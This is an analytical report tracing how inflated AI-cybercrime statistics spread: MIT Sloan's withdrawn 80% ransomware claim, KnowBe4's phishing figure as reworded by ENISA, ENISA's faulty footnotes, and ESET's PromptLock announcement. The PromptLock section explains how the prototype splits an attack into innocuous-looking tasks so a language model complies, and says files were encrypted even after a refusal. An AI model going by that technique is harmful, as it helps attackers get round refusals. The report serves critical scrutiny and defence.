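| Akira and FunkSec, whose sources mention AI in the title | 388 | 13.8% |
| FunkSec alone | 74 | 2.6% |

The method can't detect a trend either. Siegel and colleagues describe a "surge in AI-driven ransomware attacks", but their longer table shows that the same eight groups carried out 2,262 of the ten groups' 2,751 attacks in 2023, or 82.2%. By their method, AI's share fell slightly in 2024.

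Elsewhere, the paper gives examples of behavior it attributes to AI. The REvil gang set its ransom demands according to the victim's finances. LockBit's software often starts encrypting files at night or on a weekend. Clop concentrates on valuable business documents and skips system files. A criminal could do all this without AI, using a company's annual accounts, a calendar and a list of file types. The paper also describes WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered. It says only that the Emotet and Ryuk malware has "AI-like features", which is a much weaker claim.

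In the paper, the authors also jump from groups that use AI to attacks driven by AI. On one page they attribute 80.83% of attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", which would describe the sum fairly if the labels were right. But in the summary they write that AI "drives" 80% of attacks, and the title includes "AI-Driven". Someone who read only the title and summary would have no reason to suspect that the authors had counted groups.

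### From MIT Sloan to the trade press

MIT staff were the first to repeat the figure. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, the research centre that published the paper, held a conference for its members on 20 and 21 May 2025. According to the centre's summary, *AI and Cybersecurity*, co-director Stuart Madnick told the audience that 80% of ransomware attacks were now AI-driven. The summary introduces this claim with "Not surprisingly". Michael Siegel, the paper's lead author and the centre's other co-director, chaired a panel that included his co-author Vidit Baxi of Safe Security.

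The wider public heard about it in September from an article by Zach Church on MIT Sloan's website. MIT has since rewritten the article, but other sites preserve parts of the original. Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, a page of extracts from the technology news site The Register, gives the old title as "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". A blogger's summary, Notaspampeanas's *MIT researchers found 80% of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence*, says Church reported that AI "powered" 80% of the attacks.

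SecureWorld, which runs security conferences and a news site, had published the story by 11 September. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, assured readers that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and came from "comprehensive, real-world data". Much of the article closely follows MIT's, and its last sentence, on Siegel's research into industrial control systems, is nearly identical to Church's. But Sivesind also attributes 189 attacks to ALPHV, the number from the table with the swapped rows, so SecureWorld must have had the paper or someone's notes on it. The paper's footnotes are on the same page as that table, and a reporter with the page open could have seen how little evidence supported the labels by reading eight titles.

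The wording varied from site to site. On the same day, Çelebi (2025) wrote in *MIT Sloan*, on the technology site Dataconomy, that 80% of attacks "now rely on AI". Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025), another post from the Security Bloggers Network, said criminals used AI "80.8% of the time", and the same text appeared on the blogging site Steemit. TechRadar inverted the figure in its headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, without realising that the 20% represented two gangs.

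These changes are small compared with those reporters made to Veriti's figures. The exaggeration was already in the paper's title, so even a reporter who copied it accurately would mislead readers. Asking the authors for a quotation wouldn't have helped, but calling someone who investigates ransomware attacks probably would have, judging by how such investigators reacted when they finally read the paper.

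### Criticism and withdrawal

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher who tracks ransomware gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" on social media in late October and objected that the cited sources don't support the labels. In a post that Gooding quotes, Beaumont denied that REvil used AI to set its ransom demands and added that "CISA never said that". Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping the WannaCry outbreak, said he laughed at the title and then "even harder" at the methodology. Beaumont also wrote about the paper on the blog DoublePulsar, in a series called "CyberSlop", a name for baseless claims about AI threats from trusted institutions.

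Gooding's article came out on 30 October, and MIT responded by taking the paper offline within a day. A note in its place said MIT was updating the paper "based on some recent reviews". MIT Sloan also retitled its article *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense* and removed the 80% figure. An editor's note at the top says that the article no longer refers to "a working paper that is being updated", but doesn't explain what the paper claimed or what was wrong with it.

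TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes a statement in which Siegel summed up the paper differently, saying that ransomware gangs are increasingly using AI, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare now. This position is reasonable, but it isn't the one in the paper. Siegel and colleagues had promised "hard data and real-world evidence" and reported AI's share to two decimal places, which implies that they already had a way to measure it. TechRadar's story has no comment from Safe Security, which employed half of the paper's authors.

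Critics also alleged a conflict of interest. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, two MIT professors sit on the board of Safe Security, which funds the collaboration. Beaumont himself alleged that they sit on its *technical advisory* board. That is a weaker tie, since advisers don't run a company, but readers would still want to know about it. The paper's title page lists all four authors' employers and mentions no other interests.

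The commercial interest is easier to see in the recommendations. Siegel and colleagues urge companies to embrace AI in managing cyber risk, which is what Safe Security sells. To support their recommendation on using AI to quantify risk, they cite a post from Safe Security's blog about how its product is "transforming" the field. This doesn't prove that the company influenced the count, and anyone can check why the count was wrong without knowing who paid for it.

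Beaumont's point about the sources is easy to confirm, but investigators would struggle to establish Beaumont's other claim, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". They can usually find out that an intruder used a stolen password, but not whether the intruder used a chatbot to write the email that tricked an employee into giving it away. AI could therefore have played a minor part in many attacks in 2024 without leaving evidence.

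TechRadar and Techzine made a worse argument, that Google's AI search summary also contradicted the figure. Techzine said the feature "automatically checks information", but it uses a language model to summarise web pages, which by then included the critics' posts.

Gooding cites better evidence, including the telecoms company Verizon's 2025 review of data breaches. Verizon found ransomware in 44% of confirmed breaches. Attackers got in mainly through stolen credentials and software flaws, and Verizon reported no sign that AI was running the attacks. Gooding also points out that ENISA's October 2025 threat report doesn't support the MIT figure, although it gives a similar 80% figure for phishing.

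Siegel's own centre has published evidence that casts doubt on the claim. According to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025), a prize-winning paper by Madnick and a colleague drew on "more than 70 documented AI-related cyber incidents" from 2023 to 2025. They may not have tried to collect every case, but more than 70 incidents of all kinds in about three years is hard to reconcile with 2,272 AI-driven ransomware attacks in a single year.

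### No new version, and few corrections

The promised revision seems never to have been published. The centre's newsletter for the last three months of 2025 covers its prizes, conferences and press appearances, but mentions neither the withdrawal nor a new version. In May 2026, half a year after the withdrawal, Church's article still had the note about a paper "being updated" and no link to a replacement.

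MIT has been more open about another much-discussed AI paper, by a former doctoral student, on how AI affects scientific discovery. *Assuring an accurate research record*, a statement published by MIT Economics, named the paper and quoted two professors who had come to doubt its validity and had reported their concerns. The cases aren't quite alike, since MIT had reviewed that paper confidentially under its research integrity policy, while the fault in the ransomware paper was a bad inference visible in the text. But that would have made a clear correction easier to write, since it needed only one sentence explaining that 80% was the market share of eight gangs.

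Without such a sentence, little prompted anyone who had repeated the number to correct it. A copy of SecureWorld's article saved later doesn't mention the withdrawal. TechRadar covered the withdrawal but still hadn't corrected its original story in March 2026. Pixel Envy noticed that Efosa Udinmwen wrote both stories. The second mentions that "several outlets" had cited the paper, but not that TechRadar was one of them, and neither story links to the other.

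The cloud company Expedient also repeated the claim in a blog post dated 6 November 2025, a week after MIT had removed the paper. The post, *The AI Paradox* (2025), cites "a staggering 80%" from "a recent MIT Sloan analysis". Whoever wrote it had probably read one of the September stories, none of which would have given any hint of a problem.

### What MIT's name added

A working paper is a draft that researchers circulate before peer review, and sometimes they never submit it for review. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan is a consortium with paying corporate members. Gooding argues that readers who don't know this will take MIT's name as a sign of independent checking. The way people cited the paper supports this argument. SecureWorld, Dataconomy and TechRadar credited both MIT Sloan and Safe Security, but Security Boulevard's post opens by crediting "MIT Sloan cybersecurity research". Mugglehead's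 headline, *Eight out of 10 latest ransomware attacks are AI-powered, MIT says*, credits MIT alone, and the line below it calls MIT "the prestigious school". By November, Expedient's account of the figure didn't mention a vendor.

Omitting the vendor's name matters because readers discount what vendors tell them. If a company selling AI defences says it found AI in 80% of attacks, a chief security officer will probably wonder how it counted, but is much less likely to ask that about MIT. An analyst writing a government report may feel free to cite MIT without asking. Aggregators had no reason to add the vendor's name back. HEAL Security's *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization*, a post on a site for the health sector, does credit both organisations, but it calls the result a "shocking statistic" and presents it as proof of a "fundamental shift".

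MIT's involvement also had advantages. The paper included its numbers and footnotes, as academic papers normally do, so critics could check the figure and find its faults in a few days. Veriti gave no sample size for its 35%, so nobody could check that figure in the same way. MIT also had a reputation to protect. It withdrew the paper within days of the public criticism, while the syndicated copy of Veriti's post still places the flaw in OpenAI's systems. But by the time MIT withdrew the paper, it had been public for more than six months, and the news stories for about seven weeks.

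### New surveys and the first detailed cases

The old stories stayed online in 2026 (Mugglehead's was still up in July), but reporters writing about AI and ransomware had newer percentages to cite. Most come from surveys in which security companies ask people what they think happened.

*Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) covers a July 2026 survey by Proofpoint, which sells email security. Of the organisations that had suffered a ransomware attack, 65% said that AI had made it more effective. It is unclear how most of them would know. When Proofpoint asked why the attack had got past their defences, 40% answered that the initial message had looked legitimate, but a careful criminal can write a convincing email without AI, and the victim would see the same email either way. Palmer's headline includes the word "say", so readers can see that this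 is the victims' opinion. Proofpoint itself went further and wrote that "evidence of AI involvement was the norm".

In October 2026, CBS News reported an even higher number under the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). The article's first sentence gives the 84% as a share of "surveyed victims", so the share of attacks could be much lower. A company that suspected AI in one of five attacks would count as a victim of AI even if the other four didn't involve it. CBS took the figure from the "2026 Ransomware Risk Report", which is almost certainly the new edition of the *Ransomware Risk Report* by Semperis, a company that sells software for protecting and restoring companies' login systems. Readers who remember the MIT figure may mistake the 84% for confirmation of it or a small increase, but the MIT figure is a share of attacks by labelled gangs, while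 the 84% is a share of survey answers.

Surveys of what people fear measure actual attacks even less directly. Gooding describes a 2025 survey of 1,100 security leaders by the security company CrowdStrike, in which 38% of the chief security officers named AI-enabled ransomware as their greatest concern. Some of them had presumably read that AI was behind 80% of attacks, which may have influenced their answers.

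There is now good evidence that some ransomware attackers use AI. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) covers research from around the time of the Black Hat security conference in August. The research found that AI was making attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the usual methods. *AI-Powered Cybersecurity and the Offence-Defence Arms Race* (Wondrasek, 2026) mentions JADEPUFFER, which the security company Sysdig has described as the first fully autonomous ransomware agent.

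The most detailed account of a single case is from the security company Bitdefender, which investigated a 3AM ransomware attack on a British school. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, published in November 2026, Baciu looks at the timing of the attacker's commands. When a command failed on 13 September, the attacker ran it again 41 seconds later, changed one part of it 49 seconds after that, and rewrote it completely for a different tool after another 47 seconds. Across nine retries, the gap stayed between 40 and 101 seconds however large the change, although a person would normally need longer for a rewrite than for a small edit. New tasks took minutes to begin. The attacker also called the school's backup software with a port and login method that don't match its manual, a typical mistake for a language model working from memory. Baciu concludes that a person probably chose the tasks and a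 model handled the retries.

Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's computer, so Baciu can't name the model or rule out that someone was pasting its answers in by hand. Martin Zugec, who contributed to the research, had complained during the MIT controversy about the industry's "obsession with fictional threats". Bitdefender describes the case as the first of its kind that it has investigated. Siegel and colleagues had written in April 2025 that AI was "now automating entire attack sequences", citing the 80% figure as evidence. If that had been true, a company that regularly investigates ransomware would have come across such a case long before the autumn of 2026.

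## How a vendor's phishing figure became an EU agency's finding

In the executive summary of its October 2025 threat report, ENISA wrote that phishing campaigns supported by AI "reportedly" made up more than 80% of "observed social engineering activity worldwide". In phishing, criminals send fake messages to steal passwords or plant malicious software. Social engineering covers every attack that works by deceiving people, including phone calls and text messages. ENISA hadn't measured that share itself; the number came from KnowBe4, a Florida company that sells phishing training and an email filter. KnowBe4 had reported some use of AI in 82.6% of the phishing emails it analysed.

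KnowBe4's figure may be roughly right for the emails it saw, but the company didn't publish enough for outsiders to check. ENISA's version is much broader, and nothing in KnowBe4's research supports it.

### What KnowBe4 counted

The figure appears on a page of highlights in KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025), which gives 82.6% as the share of phishing emails that "utilized AI" between 15 September 2024 and 14 February 2025, up 53.5% on a year earlier. KnowBe4 (2025) worded the claim a little more carefully in its press release of 20 March, writing that 82.6% of the emails "analyzed exhibited some use of AI".

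The data came from Defend, KnowBe4's email filter. Companies install Defend on top of the filtering that Microsoft or another supplier already provides, and KnowBe4 advertises it as a way to stop what those filters miss. If the other filters remove the crudest emails, those that reach Defend will be more elaborate than average, and perhaps more likely to involve AI. KnowBe4 didn't report how many emails it analysed, how many customers received them or where those customers are. The same document gives a sample size for a study of 512 phishing emails about job applications, so KnowBe4 doesn't seem to treat such numbers as secret.

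KnowBe4 also never defined "use of AI". It could mean that a language model wrote the message, that a program generated a logo or a face, or that software produced many versions of one email. KnowBe4's most detailed example is an attachment that installs ransomware. To slow down security scanners, the attacker had padded the code with harmless filler that victims would never see. KnowBe4 calls this filler both "AI-generated" and "randomly generated". If such filler counts, the 82.6% can include emails in which a person wrote every word the victim read.

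Much of the analysis is about "polymorphic" phishing. An attacker sends many slightly different versions of an email, so that a filter that has blocked one won't recognise the next. KnowBe4 found at least one polymorphic feature in 76.4% of phishing attacks in 2024. It found AI in 73.8% of all that year's phishing emails and in 90.9% of the polymorphic ones.

By KnowBe4's three figures, about 18% of the non-polymorphic phishing emails used AI, compared with 90.9% of the polymorphic ones. Out of every 100 phishing emails, 76.4 were polymorphic, and 69.4 of those used AI. Since 73.8 of the 100 used AI overall, the other 4.4 were among the 23.6 that weren't polymorphic.

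Criminals who use AI may mostly use it to produce variations, but KnowBe4 may also have treated variation itself as a sign of AI. Its press release describes polymorphic tactics in general as using "AI-generated variations". If it did treat variation this way, the count could be far too high. One of KnowBe4's examples is a subject line that reads "United Health Care" followed by "#az0vw#k8dpj". A few lines of ordinary code can add random characters to a subject line, and spammers were doing it long before ChatGPT.

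This calculation depends on the 76.4% figure, which is doubtful. On the same page, KnowBe4 charts the polymorphic share for each month, and the highest is 74.3%, in December. The share for the whole year can't be higher than that. The monthly values average 57%, close to the 57.49% that KnowBe4 gives for mass-mailed "commodity" attacks, so the chart may cover only those, although it isn't labelled that way. If 57% is the right share for all phishing, AI was present in about half of the non-polymorphic emails, and the link between AI and variation is much weaker.

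KnowBe4 also makes a mistake with the number 57.9%, giving it in one place as the share of phishing emails sent from hijacked accounts and in another as the *increase* in such emails. An analyst who noticed this would have had good reason to write to KnowBe4 before using its numbers, though none of this shows that the 82.6% is wrong.

### Detecting AI in an email

Every detector makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose KnowBe4's catches a share *d* of the emails that used AI and wrongly flags a share *f* of those that didn't. If the true share of AI emails is *p*, the detector will flag *dp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of all emails. Solving for the true share gives:

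*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

If a detector catches 95% of AI-written emails and flags 82.6% of a sample, the true AI share is 86% with a false-alarm rate of 5%, 72% with a rate of 50%, and 50% with a rate of 70%. False-alarm rates of 50% or more would be terrible for a program that examines prose, but they are quite possible for one that treats random characters in a subject line as evidence of AI.

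KnowBe4 published no error rates. It could probably estimate its false alarms easily by running the detector on phishing emails from 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hardly any criminals would have been using language models then, so nearly every email the detector flagged would be a mistake. KnowBe4 may well have these emails, since it charts the size of phishing attachments back to 2021.

It is hard to tell from the text alone whether AI wrote an email, especially a short one. OpenAI released a tool to detect AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. It had warned that the tool was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters. The average phishing email in KnowBe4's data has 1,058 characters, so many must be shorter than that. Newer detectors may do better, and an email filter can also examine images, code, sending addresses and other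 copies of the same message.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not always show whether a criminal had used AI. Criminals often copy genuine notices from companies such as PayPal or Microsoft. If the company used a language model to write the notice, a criminal who copies it will send AI-written text without having used AI.

The reported rise is equally hard to interpret. A 53.5% increase, to 82.6%, implies a share of about 54% a year earlier. Criminals were adopting AI in that period, but an improved or more sensitive detector would also have produced a rise.

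Rival figures also come from vendors, so they don't settle the matter. ITPro's *Email Security at an Inflection Point*, a page that promotes a 2026 report by the software company Kaseya, puts the share of phishing emails with AI-generated content at 83%. That is close to KnowBe4's figure, but without Kaseya's definition and sample, readers can't tell whether the two companies measured the same thing.

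Sometimes a rival figure doesn't measure AI use at all. The European's *AI-driven phishing surges 204%* covers research by Cofense, another email security company. In the article, 204% is the rise in phishing campaigns that carried malicious software. Cofense does argue that criminals now use AI throughout their campaigns, but the headline presents the rise in malware campaigns as a rise in AI-driven phishing.

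### How ENISA reworded it

Most of the numbers in ENISA's report come from its own collection of 4,875 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025. Its analysts gathered these mainly from public sources, with some anonymised information from EU governments and partner organisations. They acknowledge the limits of this method, including that more reporting of a threat may reflect the audience's interest and not an actual increase.

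ENISA's analysts took their figure for the share of phishing that involved AI from KnowBe4. They probably couldn't have worked it out from the phishing cases ENISA had collected. ENISA classed the outcome of about 73% of those cases as unknown, and whether a sender used AI is usually harder to find out than what the email led to.

In the body of the report, ENISA wrote that "reportedly over 80% of all phishing emails identified" from September 2024 to February 2025 used AI "to some extent". A footnote links only to KnowBe4's report. The quoted wording is fairly close to the original and keeps the dates and the vagueness about what AI did, but it omits that the emails came from one company's filter. The main change is in the first half of the sentence, where ENISA attributes the figure to criminals using language models "to craft more convincing phishing emails". KnowBe4 hadn't broken the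 82.6% down by type of AI or tested whether the emails were convincing.

ENISA introduced this as "a predictable trend", much as MIT's research centre had introduced its own 80% figure with "Not surprisingly". Analysts who expect a number to be high have less reason to check how it was obtained.

The executive summary makes a much broader claim. KnowBe4 counted emails, but the summary refers to campaigns, which can each consist of one email or thousands. KnowBe4's filter scans only email, while social engineering also includes fraudulent phone calls and fake security prompts on websites, which ENISA describes elsewhere in the report. The summary also says "worldwide", although KnowBe4's data came from its unnamed customers.

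The change is large. Even if KnowBe4's 82.6% held for every phishing attack in the world, phishing would have to make up about 97% of all social engineering for AI-supported phishing to reach 80% of it. In the next edition, ENISA (2026) puts phishing campaigns at 77.8%, apparently as a share of the social engineering it recorded in 2025. If both figures held, AI-supported phishing would make up about 64% of social engineering.

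Targeted phishing by email was also declining at the time as a share of attackers' attempts to get in. It fell from 41% to 31%, according to the *Threat Landscape Report 2025* from CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions. Voice phishing and fake security prompts became more common. Attackers use AI for some of this, such as cloning voices, but a count of emails can't measure how often.

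The rest of ENISA's sentence is garbled too. It lists "model poisoning" among the techniques that helped the phishers, but the body of the report describes poisoned AI models as a way to smuggle malicious code to software developers who download them, which has little to do with phishing. Whoever wrote the summary, whether a language model or a person in a hurry, seems to have compressed a long section on AI into one sentence and attached the most striking number to all of it.

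An official who reads only the summary can't easily tell where the 80% figure came from. It appears a few lines below ENISA's finding that phishing accounted for 60% of intrusions, which comes from the agency's own incident data. The summary has no footnotes, so the word "reportedly" is the only sign that the two figures have different sources.

### What happened to "reportedly"

ENISA repeated the summary's version rather than the more accurate one from the body. Its press release, *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*, contains the sentence word for word. ENISA used it again in that October's European Cybersecurity Month, an annual campaign with the European Commission to teach the public about online threats. Both texts kept "reportedly", but neither named KnowBe4.

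"Reportedly" is a weak safeguard on its own because it attributes a claim to someone else without naming them. A journalist summarising an ENISA report will naturally assume that ENISA is the source. CADE's *ENISA report warns of rising cyber threats across europe* dropped the word and stated as fact that AI-supported phishing accounts for over 80% of social engineering "incidents globally". Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA* described ENISA as "claiming" the figure, which conveys some doubt but credits the claim to the wrong organisation.

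The outlets that stayed closest to ENISA's text kept the word "reportedly". Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report* quoted the more careful sentence from the body of the report. Al Jundi's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups, ENISA warns* kept the word because it copied the press release almost verbatim. A summary by Breached.company also kept it and wrote of "phishing campaigns", which is closer to what KnowBe4 had measured than ENISA's own summary is.

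On 17 October 2025, KnowBe4 published *Phishing Remains the Top Initial Access Vector in Cyberattacks Across Europe*, a blog post about ENISA's findings. The post quotes the sentence about "more than 80 percent" in full and credits it to the agency, but doesn't mention that the figure was KnowBe4's own. Below the text is an advertisement for one of the company's anti-phishing products.

This is an unusually clear case of circular sourcing. With the ChatGPT flaw, several organisations repeated Veriti's observations and so seemed to confirm them. Here, KnowBe4 produced the number and then quoted a public agency's version of it. A customer reading the post would reasonably conclude that the EU had investigated and found AI behind most attacks. KnowBe4 may not have done this on purpose. The quotations in the post match ENISA's press release, which doesn't name the source, and the claim had changed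 so much by then that KnowBe4 may not have recognised it.

A few months later, the Catalan government's cybersecurity agency gave a similar number. Catalan News' *More than 80% of email scams now use AI* (2026) reported the agency's warning about email scams with malicious links. According to Hyperight's *AI Now Powers 82% of Malicious Emails, Warns Cyber Agency*, the agency's exact figure was 82.6% and referred to *generative* AI. Neither article gives a source for the number, but it is likely KnowBe4, whose figure matches to the decimal point.

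If so, the claim had changed again, because KnowBe4 hadn't specified generative AI and only 54.9% of its phishing emails contained a phishing link. Hyperight also used the word "now", although the figure was a year old. Its article also describes the agency's plan to spend €18.6 million on 27 projects to protect public bodies and small companies. It doesn't suggest that the agency based its budget on the 82.6%, and the projects may be worthwhile whatever the true share is. Diari Catalunya's *AI Makes Cyber Scams Nearly Undetectable and Fuels Data Theft* simplified the claim further, reporting that AI now generates 82.6% of fake emails.

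| Version | More than 80% of what? | What AI did | Sign of doubt or of a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowBe4, report | Phishing emails | Attackers "utilized" it | Data from its own filter |
| KnowBe4, press release | Phishing emails it analysed | "Some use" | "Analyzed" |
| ENISA, body of report | All phishing emails identified in about six months | Used "to some extent" | "Reportedly", with a footnote to KnowBe4 |
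| ENISA, executive summary | Social engineering activity worldwide | Supported phishing campaigns | "Reportedly" |
| ENISA, press release | Same | Same | "Reportedly" |
| Breached.company | Phishing campaigns | Used in them | "Reportedly" |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Social engineering | Powered phishing | "Claiming", of ENISA |
| CADE | Social engineering incidents globally | Supported phishing campaigns | None in the sentence |
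| Catalan agency, in Hyperight | Emails with malicious links | Crafted the content | Credits the agency |
| Diari Catalunya | Fake emails | Generated them | Credits the agency |

### Twenty-six wrong footnotes

ENISA's footnote to KnowBe4 leads to a real document that contains the number, but some of the agency's other footnotes were wrong. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, grew suspicious of two ENISA reports from October and November 2025 because many passages seemed inconclusive. They tried the source links and found that a large number didn't work. According to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which relies on a Der Spiegel article, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of the reports were wrong, or about 5%.

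Links often stop working for innocent reasons, such as a company reorganising its website, but the researchers suspected AI because of the kind of mistakes they found. One link, supposedly to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group, had "APT29" in its address. Many security companies use that name, but Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. A language model trained on text containing both Microsoft's addresses and the name APT29 can easily combine them into a plausible address for a page that never existed.

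"All it would have taken was one click," said Christian Dietrich, a professor at the university and one of the researchers. Linus Neumann of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, called the affair "embarrassing" for an agency that is supposed to be Europe's main source of independent expertise.

ENISA admitted "deficiencies" to Der Spiegel and took responsibility. It blamed human error and said it had allowed AI to make "minor editorial revisions". That doesn't fully explain the links, since a minor revision shouldn't introduce a new source. Perhaps someone asked a model to tidy the footnotes and it rewrote some of the addresses, in which case many of the original sources may have been real. The opening pages of the October report, which list its authors, contributors and legal notices, don't mention AI assistance.

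That October report, the *Threat Landscape*, contains the phishing figure. Its change log has two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, and both read "References edited". *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, describes the revised version as having corrected "some links", but ENISA didn't list which ones.

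After the revisions, the January version still has the sentence about social engineering worldwide and the mistaken one about ChatGPT's infrastructure. Dietrich's one click would not have caught either error, because both footnotes lead to genuine vendor publications. To catch the phishing error, an editor would have had to open KnowBe4's report and notice that it was about emails. That takes slightly longer than testing a link, and a reviewer could start with the few numbers in the executive summary.

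### ENISA's new rules

In April 2026, ENISA adopted a policy on its use of AI that also binds its contractors (ENISA, 2026). Staff must acknowledge any use of AI and may not copy its output directly into public documents. They may use it to edit, proofread and help with an initial draft, but not to write significant portions of a public report. They may also use it to gather public data, as long as it isn't their only method of analysis. Before publication, a person must check the whole report, explicitly including its references and footnotes.

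ENISA's *Threat Landscape*, published in September 2026, opens with a disclaimer stating that ENISA used AI "in a limited capacity" to collect and process data and that experts reviewed the results. According to the disclaimer, the report contains no AI-generated content, and all its references were accessible at publication.

These are sensible answers to the problem the German researchers found, but they do less about vendor statistics. A person who checks a footnote under the new policy might only confirm that the link works and the document exists, and KnowBe4's report would pass. The policy doesn't require anyone to ask how a company arrived at a percentage. That requirement would be unusual in a policy on AI, but someone should have asked that question about the phishing figure.

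The new edition covers all of 2025 and draws on 8,257 incidents, again mainly from public sources (Pogorelec, 2026, *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target*). Its executive summary is more restrained about AI. The 2025 summary called AI "a defining element of the threat landscape" and followed this with the 80% figure. The new one describes AI's "continued integration" into attacks by criminals, states and propagandists, and gives no percentage. The highlights in ENISA's press release, *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*, include a prediction that attackers will increasingly use new AI models, also without a figure.

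## PromptLock, the university prototype reported as AI ransomware

On 26 August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced "the first known AI-powered ransomware" and named it PromptLock. In the second paragraph of its report, ESET (2025) said it had not seen the program in any attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. PromptLock was indeed a prototype, which researchers at New York University (NYU) had built for a paper. Of 13 early stories and alerts, 12 included ESET's caveat, but most put it well below the headline. After PromptLock's origin became known, several outlets blamed ESET for a claim it hadn't made.

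### What the prototype could do

PromptLock carries instructions in plain English instead of the ready-made code that ordinary ransomware uses to find and encrypt a victim's files. It sends the instructions to a language model, which writes a short program for each step, and then runs each program. The model in ESET's samples was gpt-oss:20b, which OpenAI had released that month for anyone to download. An attacker can run it on a private server, where OpenAI can't see or refuse the requests.

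*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) divides an attack into four stages. The program lists the computer's files, picks out the sensitive ones, then copies, encrypts or destroys them, and finally writes the victim a ransom note. The model receives only one task at a time, worded like an ordinary request, so it usually complies. In one test, a larger model refused to print the contents of private files, but the program still encrypted them.

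The prototype can't break into a computer. Raz and colleagues assume that the attacker is already inside, and they left out any means of spreading to other machines, gaining extra privileges or actively evading security software. The prototype also needs access to a language model. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock*, one of the more careful early stories, explains that typical computers can't run the model themselves and that a well-protected network might block connections to an external one. NYU went further, calling the prototype "non-functional outside of the contained lab environment" in an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*.

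Even in the laboratory, gpt-oss:20b made mistakes. It followed the chosen cipher correctly in only one of eight runs where it encrypted the files. An adapted decryption program could undo most of the errors, but Raz and colleagues warn that a few could make files unrecoverable. That would be a problem for a criminal who wants victims to pay to get their files back.

Two news outlets misreported one of the study's results. NYU's student newspaper, Washington Square News (2025), reported that the models identified 63–96% of the sensitive files, depending on their environment. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* gives the same range. That range combines two different measures from the paper. On average, the smaller model found 63% of the sensitive files and the larger one 69%. The 96% is how often the larger model succeeded in attacking the files it had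 already picked. The share of sensitive files found varied by type of machine, from 38% on an industrial controller to 83% on a personal computer. Both outlets had been in contact with the NYU team or had its press release, so the mix-up may have started at the university.

### From upload to update

VirusTotal is a Google-owned site that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs. ESET told The Hacker News (2025) that somebody in the United States had uploaded the PromptLock files there on 25 August. Lead author Md Raz confirmed in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the NYU team, which was doing final tests, had uploaded them. Raz said that no major antivirus product had flagged the program. According to iTnews, the team had not clearly marked the upload as academic work.

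ESET's Anton Cherepanov looks through new uploads to VirusTotal every day. He found PromptLock there on 25 August, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks*, or on the morning of the 26th, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU's Work* (2025). ESET announced the find on X on the 26th, in a post that Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reproduced, so the company spent very little time looking for the author first.

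The Bitcoin address in PromptLock's ransom instructions appeared to belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified creator of Bitcoin. Criminals who used it would have sent their victims' money to someone else. ESET mentioned the address in its posts, and it fits the company's guess that PromptLock was a proof of concept.

ESET's press release of 27 August was more alarming than its report. ESET moved the caveat to the last of five bullet points and followed it, in the same sentence, with "the threat it represents is very real". ESET had written in the report that the function for destroying data appeared not to exist yet, but in the release it described the function as "already embedded in the code, though it remains inactive for now", which implied that someone only had to switch it on. A local newspaper's wire feed ran the release unchanged the same day.

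It isn't clear when ESET learned that PromptLock was NYU's work. *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, a notice from NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, dates this to "two days later", which would be about 28 August. ESET added its public update on 3 September. If NYU's date is right, ESET left its report uncorrected for nearly a week, and another copy of the press release went out on 30 August. But the notice is only a few lines long, and its "two days" may be approximate.

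Most follow-up stories appeared on 4 and 5 September, according to the OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in an international log of AI incidents and hazards. On 5 September, Mexico Business News' *ESET Unveils PromptLock* (2025) still presented the discovery as new. It also dropped the word "potential" from ESET's description of PromptLock as "a potential turning point" in how criminals operate.

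In its update, ESET wrote that NYU's research supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept. It added that "our findings remain valid" and that the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. ESET put the update at the top of its report, but the press release still did not mention NYU in July 2026.

### The caveat in 13 stories

The table covers 12 news stories and one government alert, nearly all from the first three days. The sample includes many of the outlets a security professional would read, but it is not random. "Caveat" here means any statement that PromptLock was a proof of concept or unfinished.

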